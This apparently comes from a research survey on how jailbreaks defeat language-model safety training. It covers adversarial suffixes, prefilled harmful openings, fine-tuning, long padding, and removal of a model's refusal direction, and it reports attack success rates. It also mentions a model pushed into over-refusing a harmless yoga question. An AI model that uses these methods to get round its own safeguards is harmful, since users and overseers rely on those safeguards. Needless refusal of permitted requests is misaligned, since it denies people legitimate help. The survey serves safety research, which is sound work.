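| Share of 32 requests answered | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 3% | 0% |
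| Told to open with an agreeable phrase | 22% | 28% | 0% |
| Told to open with "Hello!" | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Told not to use refusal phrases | 25% | 28% | 16% |
| Same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On GPT-4 the agreeable phrase worked for 7 requests and "Hello!" for 2. Both prompts dictate an opening, so the gap suggests that the wording of the opening matters. But GPT-4's results alone are weak evidence for this. Even in the most favourable case, where the 2 requests were among the 7, chance would produce a split as lopsided as the remaining 5 to 0 about 6% of the time. The gap was wider on GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 9 to 1, and chance is a poor explanation for it. Forbidding refusal phrases had a clear effect on both models, at 8 to 0 and 9 to 0.

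Samples of this size are large enough to detect a large difference but too small to measure it well. Seven successes in 32 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 39%, and zero successes in 32 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

Claude's zero for the agreeable phrase is easy to misread, because language modelling can continue from the phrase only after the model has written it. In the example that Wei and colleagues print, Claude refused immediately and never wrote the phrase, so that refusal is not evidence against a tendency to continue from it.

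The Base64 attack, Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalisation, also depended on how the answer began. On GPT-4 it succeeded for 34% of the requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64, but for only 9% when just the request was encoded and 6% when just the answer was. Wei and colleagues infer that the words a model has already written influence whether it refuses. If so, the attack also relied on competing objectives, the other failure mode.

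They call their own evidence "indirect confirmation", and it is even more indirect for adversarial suffixes because none of the prompts in the set was an optimised suffix. Every prompt was one that a person could write and that the model could follow as an instruction or decode.

### Safety training at each position in the answer

With an open model, a researcher can skip the instruction and write the opening directly. Qi and colleagues did this after finding that a chat model and its base model differ mainly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write the answers to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions. For each position $k$ in an answer $y$ to request $x$ they computed

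$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. Both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B showed the concentration at the start. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found the same concentration in the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

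Some of the decline after the first few tokens may have little to do with safety. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Lin and colleagues that chat models and their base models also converge as ordinary answers get longer. So the curve shows that a chat model's predictions late in a harmful answer are similar to its base model's, but it doesn't establish that the first few tokens determine whether the answer is safe.

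Prefilling tests that more directly. Qi and colleagues gave the harmful requests to the base models, which had no safety training. Without prefilling, Llama 2's base model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma's to 85.4%. When the researchers prefilled a few words of refusal, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the words. Language modelling was enough to continue most of these refusals.

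Then they did the reverse and gave the safety-trained models the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The first five tokens had most of the effect, raising Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from almost zero to 42.1%. The rate was 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty.

This is the strongest behavioural evidence that the first tokens of an answer pull the model towards continuing it, because the prompt stays the same throughout. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the answer can't change what the model has already computed at the request and the chat template tokens. Any tendency to refuse that formed there remains, yet the model complies about half the time. An experiment with an adversarial suffix can't isolate the effect of the opening, because the suffix changes both the prompt and the opening.

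Random sampling gives similar evidence without prefilled words. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat each HEx-PHI request, with no adversarial text added, under several dozen sampling settings and kept the most harmful answer. For 54.9% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. They attribute this to the model sometimes missing its usual refusal by chance and then continuing the answer. Taking the worst of so many attempts inflates the figure.

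Later training also seems to weaken safety mainly by changing the first tokens of the answer. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions and answers raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original but constrained later tokens only weakly. The rate then rose only to 4.6%. With a weak penalty at every position, it reached 86.2%, so the stronger penalty on the first tokens prevented most of the increase.

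The more recent *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) changed the format of the answer. On questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused less when they had to reply with a single letter. In free-form answers, "I" opened the large majority of Llama's refusals and almost none of its other answers, and a one-letter reply is too short for "I cannot". The effect appeared in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the format seems to matter more than the subject. But the multiple-choice format may also make a question look more like a harmless exam, which would weaken refusal before the answer starts.

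### Training a model to recover from a bad start

If safety training fails because it is shallow, making it deeper should help. Qi and colleagues built training examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. With $h_{\le k}$ for the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and $r$ for a refusal, they minimised

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

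The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, to keep ordinary behaviour unchanged. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used only 256 harmful requests. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat after its normal safety training, because Meta had not released the data needed to start from scratch. The model lost little general ability. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of everyday instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. As intended, it now differed much more from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. The results of the attacks are below.

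| Attack success rate | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The requests in AdvBench come from the original GCG paper. The fall in GCG's success supports the idea that suffixes exploit shallow safety training. But half of the training examples were ordinary refusals, so part of the improvement may come from the model being more likely to begin its answer with a refusal.

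In the retrained model, GCG suffixes still succeeded 18% to 19% of the time, compared with roughly 3% to 5% for prefilling. If a suffix only produced the opening, its success rate could hardly exceed the rate for prefilling. The suffixes therefore seem to keep affecting the answer after the opening, at least in this model.

That inference has two weak points. The prefilled words came from another model's harmful answers, whereas GCG aims for an agreeable phrase that restates the request, and the retrained model may recover better from one than from the other. Qi and colleagues also ran a new GCG search against the retrained model and reported the best three of ten runs, while prefilling involved no search. The gap is more striking, though, because the GCG tests kept Llama 2's official system prompt, a block of developer instructions that stresses safety. The prefilling tests left it out because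 attacks usually succeed more often without it.

Later work also finds that depth matters, but only up to a point. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a staged version on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, and the resulting models resisted prefilling better. But *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* reports that training with harmful openings of ten tokens gave the best balance, and that models trained on much longer ones failed to return to a refusal.

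In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled models' answers with up to thousands of harmful tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, models given recovery training like Qi and colleagues' still refused about 40% of the time, while ordinary chat models hardly refused at all. The training examples had stopped at 100 tokens, so the effect of the training carried over to longer answers but weakened with length.

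### Models that agree and then refuse

An agreeable opening doesn't commit a model to a harmful answer. In *EnJa*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a "regret phenomenon" in GCG attacks. In their example, a model promises help, restates the request and then refuses. Ben-Tov and colleagues saw the same result with suffixes that failed. These reversals show that starting to comply doesn't always switch the model into a compliant mode, contrary to what Zou and colleagues suggested.

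How often prefilling draws a harmful answer from recent models depends heavily on the wording of the opening. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested prefilling across 50 open models with 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On six of the newest models, a general phrase of agreement succeeded for 19.6% of the requests on average. An agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded for 47.1%, and the best of the more elaborate openings for 73.7%. Each request got five tries with different wording, so these rates are higher than a single try would give.

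The remaining 80% after a general agreement is an upper limit on how often the models went back to refusing. Struppek and colleagues required two automatic judges to rate an answer as strong help, so a vague or irrelevant answer also counted as a failure.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues prefilled answers with real harmful content, then counted refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot". With 25 harmful tokens prefilled, fewer than 10% of answers to AdvBench requests turned into refusals, even in recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer openings, but with 100 tokens prefilled it refused less than a quarter of the time.

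So models rarely go back to refusing once an answer contains harmful detail, but they may often do so after a bare promise of help. Language modelling would explain this difference. "Sure, I can help" is a plausible start for many kinds of answer, including a partial or cautious one, while several lines of instructions make more instructions likely. The result also fits the design of GCG, which uses a target that restates the request.

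Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before their final answer, and they can reverse course between the two. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning, models in the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, along with GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, often wrote the harmful material there and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or runnable code. The larger gpt-oss model usually rejected the request even during its reasoning, and only 25% of requests succeeded with at least one of 115 prefilled openings. Across most model families, size made little difference.

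Something similar can happen when a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found in *When Refusals Fail* that a small percentage of refusals came only after the agent had begun the harmful task.

In reasoning models, the late refusals tend to come just after a fixed marker that ends the reasoning. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues produced a comparable effect on purpose by interrupting a harmful answer and inserting the chat template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. That text was still in the context, so its presence alone doesn't force the model to continue. The tendency to continue seems to depend on the model treating the next token as part of the same answer, and a marker that normally comes before a new answer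 can interrupt it.

### Long harmless text

Some results are hard to explain with any theory that depends on harmful or agreeable words. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, combined harmful requests with long passages of harmless text on a related subject. On 80 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, the success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 23.7% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose only from 23% to 29%. Mistral-7B refused less as the text grew longer, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because the length also made it worse at the task. The position of the request within the text also affected the results.

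Context contamination in its original sense describes this poorly, since the added text contains no harmful answer to imitate. Dilution looks more promising, because an attention head's weights sum to one, so every extra token may take some weight away from the request. But length alone does not seem to explain the effect, since Shah and colleagues found a much smaller one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the added text was about an unrelated subject.

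They suggest that relevant text draws more attention away from the request because the model attends to it more, which would be a selective kind of dilution. They also point out that safety training usually places a refusal directly after a harmful request, so a request surrounded by pages of other material is unfamiliar, a case of mismatched generalisation. Both suggestions are hypotheses. Language modelling is another possible explanation, because a model may naturally continue several pages of informative prose on a subject with more of the same. The success rates are consistent with all three explanations.

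Padding can raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model. Hadeliya and colleagues gave agents harmful tasks with up to 200,000 random tokens added. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half its initial level according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. The agents also got worse at harmless tasks, and Grok 4 Fast's ability to do them dropped to zero with the most padding, so fewer refusals did not mean more successful harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the added refusals had causes other than safety training.

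These findings apply only partly to adversarial suffixes. A GCG suffix is far too short to dilute a request by its length. If it works by dilution at all, its few tokens must receive an unusually large share of the attention, which researchers can measure.

### Combined attacks

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* takes the success of combined jailbreaks as evidence for mismatched generalisation. It argues that safety training teaches a model to resist familiar techniques one at a time, and that there are too many combinations for training to cover. In tests on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate was 14.3% for one technique alone and 71.4% for three together.

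The researchers used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but the two rates correspond to success in just one category and in five. One pair of techniques also succeeded in five categories, so adding the third technique to that pair did not increase the number. The published comparison tests only one of the three techniques by itself, so it doesn't show how well each of the other two would work alone.

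Even with a bigger sample, the result would fit competing objectives equally well. The paper also suggests that the combined instructions overload the model's ability to keep track of its safety rules. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2023 that combining techniques was powerful, and their best combination succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4. They had deliberately mixed techniques based on both failure modes, so that result does not favour either.

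### A stronger pull or a weaker refusal

Prefilling comes closest to separating the effects of language modelling and safety, but it doesn't separate them completely. Harmful text at the start of the answer may strengthen the model's tendency to continue in the same way, or the computation that produces refusals may work mainly at the start of an answer and contribute little later. Both explanations are consistent with the same number of harmful answers, so counting those answers can't distinguish between them.

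The inserted template tokens restored refusals, so the model must still have had access to the information that the request or the answer was harmful. Before the tokens appeared, it may have detected the harm but continued because its tendency to continue the text was stronger, or it may not have used the information at all. With an adversarial suffix, the ambiguity exists before the model starts its answer, because the suffix can change both the tendency to continue and the tendency to refuse. To find out which one it changes, researchers have to measure the refusal signal inside the network.

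## Measurements of the refusal signal when a suffix is present

A suffix that weakens refusal should lower the refusal signal at the chat template tokens, while one that only strengthens continuation could leave the signal unchanged. Most attempts to check this rely on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024). In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the paper identified one direction in the residual stream that controls whether the model refuses.

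### The refusal direction

To compute the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They averaged the residual-stream vectors for the harmful requests at one layer and one template token, then subtracted the average for the harmless ones:

$$d = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} X(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} X(x)$$

Here $X(x)$ is the vector that the model computes for request $x$. Each combination of layer and template token gives a candidate for $d$. The team tested the candidates on separate requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

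They controlled refusal in two ways. Adding the direction means replacing $X$ with $X + d$ at every token, in the layer that $d$ came from. Removing it means subtracting whatever part of $X$ lies along $d$, at every token and every layer:

$$X' = X - \hat{d}\,(\hat{d}^{\top}X)$$

where $\hat{d}$ is $d$ scaled to length one. If a vector has a component of 3 along the refusal direction and 4 at right angles to it, removal leaves 0 and 4.

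Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Editing the weights made the removal permanent, and the edited models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. So without the refusal signal, a model's ordinary tendency to answer is often enough to produce a harmful answer.

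These interventions show what the direction does, but what it represents is less certain. The harmful and harmless requests differ both in their harmfulness and in whether the model is about to refuse, and the subtraction mixes these two differences. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent a concept such as harm or danger.

### How the signal changes with a suffix

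Arditi and colleagues studied suffixes in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model from Alibaba. They found one suffix that worked across many requests, then chose 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a fresh random string of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the residual-stream vector and the refusal direction at the last token before the answer. For a baseline, they used 128 harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

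The similarity was very high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with the random strings. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests. Since random strings of the same length did not have this effect, the added length alone does not explain the drop.

However, cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, so it can fall either because the refusal component shrinks or because the rest of the vector grows. A vector with a component of 3 along the refusal direction and 4 at right angles to it has a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. If a suffix doubled the other component to 8 and left the refusal component at 3, the similarity would drop to 0.35. The refusal signal would be the same size but a smaller share of the vector. That might still affect the model's behaviour, because transformers rescale these vectors before each layer uses them.

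A second measurement makes it unlikely that dilution is the whole explanation. Arditi and colleagues calculated how much each attention head adds along the refusal direction, a quantity that doesn't shrink when other activity grows. For the eight heads that add most on harmful requests, this amount was much lower with the adversarial suffix than with no suffix or a random string.

Arditi and colleagues then checked which tokens the same eight heads attend to from the last position in the prompt. Normally the heads attend mainly to the harmful request. With the adversarial suffix, much of their attention moved from the request to the suffix, which did not happen with random strings. This shift would explain why the heads add less to the refusal signal, but they did not test whether one change caused the other. Ben-Tov and colleagues later studied this hijacking of attention in more detail.

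Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that one suffix in one small model is a narrow basis for a general claim. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) broadened the evidence considerably in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. In each model, the three most successful suffixes reduced the similarity to the refusal direction a lot, while the three least successful reduced it only slightly.

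Failed GCG suffixes are a better control than random strings, because the same search produced both the failed and the successful suffixes. The lower refusal signal is therefore associated with success, and isn't a side effect of every string that GCG produces.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might stop refusing because it no longer represents the request as harmful. This failure of recognition would fit mismatched generalisation. The model might also still represent the request as harmful but not refuse, because something has overridden that recognition or disconnected it from refusal.

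Because the suffix comes after the request, it can't change what the network computes at the request's tokens. If the model represents the request as harmful there, it does so whatever the suffix is. The model can then fail to recognize the harm only at the suffix and template tokens, if information about the harm no longer reaches them.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the instruction, before the template tokens. According to their conference slides, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1 in Llama 2, so the two are nearly at right angles. Adding either direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse.

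To tell the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The test has a weakness, because a push towards refusal might also favour the word "No". In an example from the slides, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by directly producing words of refusal. If they are right, the signal just before the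 answer partly predicts the answer's first words. A fall in the signal then confirms that the model is about to comply, but is weaker evidence about why.

Zhao and colleagues scored each jailbreak prompt by whether the model's internal state was closer to its state for refused harmful requests or for accepted harmless ones. Refusal scores were low across the jailbreak prompts, but harmfulness scores stayed high for some. In those cases the model seems to have represented the request as harmful and complied anyway.

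Their evidence on suffixes comes from Latent Guard, a detector that classifies requests using the model's own harmfulness signal. The project page lists adversarial suffixes among the successful jailbreaks they tested it on, and a published list of results gives its accuracy on suffix prompts as 100%. So even when a suffix had worked, the detector could still identify the request as harmful from the model's internal state.

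How much a perfect score shows depends on which token the detector reads. If it reads the last token of the original request, the suffix could not have changed the signal, so a perfect score would show only that the model recognised the request as harmful before it reached the suffix. If it reads the last token of the suffix, a perfect score would be stronger evidence, because information about harm would still be present after the whole suffix. In both cases the detector only has to place the signal on the correct side of a boundary, so the signal might still be much weaker than usual.

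An earlier study led by Andy Zou, the first author of the GCG paper, also fits this account. Arditi and colleagues report that it found that adversarial suffixes had little effect on a model's representation of harmfulness, whereas their own study found that the refusal signal collapses. Both results can be correct if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

### Harm and refusal as sparse features

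Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, also separated harm from refusal, but with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The researchers applied autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and searched the features closest to the refusal direction for ones that affected whether the model refused.

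Some of these features mattered for all seven categories of harmful request in the study, and Yeo and colleagues called them refusal features. They interpreted those that mattered only for some categories as representing harm. Pushing the harm features down reduced activity in the refusal features by about half in both models, while pushing down random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Recognizing harm therefore seems to contribute to refusal, and a jailbreak could interfere with either the recognition or its effect on refusal.

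Researchers compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests in Gemma and Llama. Where the disguise worked, the refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. The harm features were 49% weaker in Gemma but only 10% weaker in Llama. Recognition of harm had partly failed in Gemma but was nearly intact in Llama, which complied anyway. Unlike a suffix, though, a disguise changes the request itself.

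GCG did not work on either Gemma or Llama, so Yeo and colleagues generated suffixes with a different method. These suffixes contain framing words such as "fictional" and "satirical", and they reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. A word that presents the request as fiction gives the model an understandable reason to comply, much as a handwritten pretext does. These suffixes are therefore poor substitutes for the garbled strings that GCG finds.

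In one example with Gemma, the word "fictional" caused a large drop in the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features then had much less additional effect than before. Yeo and colleagues take this to suggest that certain words affect refusal in much the same way as the harm features. But once a word has removed most of the refusal activity, any second intervention has less left to remove, so the same result could occur even if the word and the harm features affected refusal in different ways.

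*HARC* (2026) found that handwritten and automated jailbreaks also differ in what they suppress. A role-play prompt lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while an attack that hides the request in code lowered both. PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, reduced the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal. Because jailbreaks vary this much, a finding about jailbreaks in general may not hold for suffixes.

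### Movement in other directions

The refusal direction is one line in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a suffix may move the model's internal state in many other ways. Ball and colleagues measured the total amount of this other movement. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the residual-stream vector when a suffix is added to a request. They split it into

$$\text{push} = -\,d^{\top}\Delta, \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \big\lVert\, \Delta - \hat{d}\,(\hat{d}^{\top}\Delta) \,\big\rVert$$

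The push is the movement against the refusal direction, and the orthogonal shift is the length of the remaining movement. The researchers tested each suffix on the 99 requests for which it had not been optimised, giving 990,000 combinations per model. They then used logistic regression to estimate how well the two quantities predicted success, first separately and then together with the strength of the refusal signal before the suffix was added.

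| Coefficient per standard deviation | Push alone | Orthogonal shift alone | Push, joint model | Orthogonal shift, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.59 | 1.44 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.87 | 0.08 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.56 | 2.54 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 1 means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. In the joint model, the same increase in the push multiplies the odds by about 3 for Llama 3.2 and about 37 for Llama 2. The orthogonal shift predicts success fairly well by itself in three of the models, but it loses most of its predictive power once the regression includes the push, because suffixes that produce a large shift tend to produce a large push too.

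This evidence favours weakened refusal as the explanation, but it is a weak test of a continuation drive. The orthogonal shift combines movement in thousands of directions into one length, which could easily hide a strong effect from one of them. A suffix that moves the state a short way in a direction that favours continuing would get a lower value than one that moves it a long way in irrelevant directions.

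*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) matched some of the movement to named concepts. The researchers had language models write pairs of stories, one showing a concept and the other its opposite, and used the difference in average activations as the direction for each of 1,036 pairs. They then ran a faster version of GCG on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared the vector at the last template token with and without the suffix.

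The largest shifts were towards the unsafe ends of safety-related pairs, including generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. These shifts were present before the model wrote the first word of its answer, so harmful text in the answer can't have caused them. Context contamination in its original sense therefore doesn't explain them. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher. This suggests a link with mismatched generalisation, since Base64 attacks also rely on encoded requests, but it is a single result from one model.

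A shift towards harmful compliance could mean that the suffix strengthened the model's tendency to comply or that it weakened the tendency to refuse. Moving towards one end of a direction is the same as moving away from the other, so if one end represents producing harmful content and the other represents declining to, both changes would give the same reading. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a high reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction, which could include the refusal direction itself. They chose their concepts for relevance to AI safety, so a general tendency to continue text might not be among them.

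They also steered the models' activations against the unsafe directions. This lowered Qwen3-8B's average score for how harmful and useful its answers were from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same strength lowered it to 0.377, so about a third of the drop may have come from disturbing the model in any direction. For Llama-3.1-8B the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, and random directions barely changed it. The directions evidently influence whether the attack succeeds. But each push was half as long as a typical residual-stream vector, and a push that large could defeat a suffix equally well whether the suffix had strengthened continuation or weakened refusal.

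### Whether a weaker refusal signal is enough

If suffixes worked only by suppressing the refusal direction, removing it directly should succeed about as often as GCG does. Arditi and colleagues published both success rates for several models, using the same harmful requests and each model's default system prompt.

| Attack success rate | Request alone | Refusal direction removed | GCG, separate suffix for each request |
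|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 36.0% |

In the Qwen models, the two rates are almost equal. A suffix could therefore succeed in these models just by lowering the refusal signal, because the model normally tends to answer. The similar rates don't prove this, since two attacks can reach the same rate by different means.

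On the Llama 2 models, GCG succeeds more often than removing this one direction does, and on the largest model it succeeds about eight times as often. Its suffixes must therefore do something that removing the direction doesn't. They might suppress other signals that support refusal, or they might strengthen compliance. The system prompt is part of the explanation, since without it, removing the direction succeeded 61% to 80% of the time on the same models. Llama 2's safety instructions seem to sustain refusal in some other way, although further tests led Arditi and colleagues to think that the content of the instructions isn't the whole reason.

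*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a version of GCG whose only objective is to move the model's internal state away from the refusal direction, instead of making the model produce an agreeable opening. The paper reports that this method can produce suffixes that suppress refusal.

If a search for suffixes that lower the refusal signal failed to produce successful attacks, that would be weak evidence that a suffix must also promote compliance, because the search can fail for other reasons. A suffix may lower the signal at the layer and token where the researcher measures it, while later layers rebuild the signal from information in the request. Removing the refusal direction by hand prevents this by acting at every layer and token. A model with no refusal signal may also write something irrelevant, which counts as a failed attack even though the model did not refuse.

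For Llama 3.2, Ball and colleagues added a term to the GCG loss that rewarded suffixes for pushing against the refusal direction. At the best of the six weights they tried for this term, the share of request and suffix combinations that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. At two other weights, it fell to about 1%. Pushing against refusal therefore helps up to a point, but it can interfere with the original goal of making the agreeable opening likely.

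Rewarding orthogonal movement also raised success, from 1.5% to 2.7% at the best weight. This is some evidence that movement away from the refusal line contributes to an attack. But the gain was measured on only 2,000 combinations, many of which shared a suffix, so chance could account for a good part of it.

### How a continuation drive could escape notice

A lower refusal signal seems to count against the idea that suffixes strengthen language modelling. The difficulty is that a stronger tendency to continue could itself lower the measured signal. At the last layer this is a matter of arithmetic. Leaving out some rescaling, the score for each possible next token is the product of the final vector $X$ and a fixed vector $u$ that belongs to the token. The difference between the score $a$ for "Sure" and the score $r$ for the first word of a refusal is therefore

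$$a - r = (u_{\text{Sure}} - u_{\text{refusal}})^{\top} X$$

This difference changes only when $X$ moves along the direction $u_{\text{Sure}} - u_{\text{refusal}}$. $X$ moves the same way along this direction whether one part of the network promotes "Sure" or another part stops promoting refusal.

A similar problem arises in the middle layers, where researchers usually take the refusal direction, although the equation doesn't apply exactly there. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it is about to refuse and on prompts it is about to answer. Anything that makes the model more inclined to answer may therefore reduce the measured refusal signal.

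Suppose certain heads normally add 5 units along the refusal direction. One suffix reduces their contribution to 1. A second suffix leaves it at 5 but causes other heads to add −4. The total is 1 in both cases, although only the first suffix has weakened the source of refusal. A researcher has to measure the two groups of heads separately to tell these cases apart.

Arditi and colleagues' measurement of individual heads is therefore more informative than the fall in the total. The heads that normally write the refusal signal wrote much less of it, as in the first case. But the team selected those eight heads because they promote refusal, so the measurement could not show whether the suffix also caused other heads to counteract the signal.

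In some newer measurements, part of the refusal signal survives a successful attack. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct using only requests that the model refused without the attack and answered with it. Under attack, the middle layers still showed substantial activity along the refusal direction. Some heads in early layers contributed much less than they did without the attack, while others in the middle layers contributed as much or more.

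If suffixes work by making language modelling outweigh refusal, some of the refusal signal should survive. Yin and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which the loss of a few early heads lets the attack bypass refusal even though later safety signals remain. Their sample pooled GCG with handwritten-style and automated attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the signal survives suffixes specifically. This pooling may explain why their result differs from the near-complete collapse of the signal in Qwen 1.8B.

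The clearest evidence that a refusal signal can be present without stopping the model comes from measurements taken after the answer has begun. With the role-play prompt and with PAIR, *HARC* found that both the harmfulness and the refusal signals returned strongly while the model was writing its harmful answer, yet the model continued. This fits the earlier evidence from prefilled answers that a model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has started. Part of the returning signal may reflect the harmful text itself. *HARC*'s comparison also did not include adversarial suffixes, so it doesn't show whether the refusal signal returns in the same way after a suffix has produced the opening of the answer.

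## Causal tracing of the suffix's influence through attention

A suffix can lower the refusal signal at the chat template tokens only through attention. Researchers can block attention from those tokens to the suffix and check whether the attack still works. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this in the study that introduced the idea of hijacking. A suffix hijacks attention when it supplies most of what attention adds to the last tokens before the answer.

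Hijacking is also the most precise account of context contamination so far. The survey that applied that phrase to GCG did not specify what the suffix contaminates or how. In the hijacking account, the suffix contaminates the activations at the template tokens through the information that attention carries there. Researchers can measure and change both the activations and that information.

The team combined 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open chat model from Google, with 741 harmful instructions, giving 889,200 prompts. They repeated the key checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The suffixes are not all independent, because they come from 300 GCG runs and include strings from intermediate steps of the same runs. But the mixture is useful because it contains both weak and strong suffixes from the same kind of search.

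### Cutting the path to the template tokens

The main experiment is called attention knockout. An attention head first computes a raw score $s_{j,i}$ for how much token $j$ should draw on token $i$, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{j,i} = \frac{e^{s_{j,i}}}{\sum_{k \le j} e^{s_{j,k}}}$$

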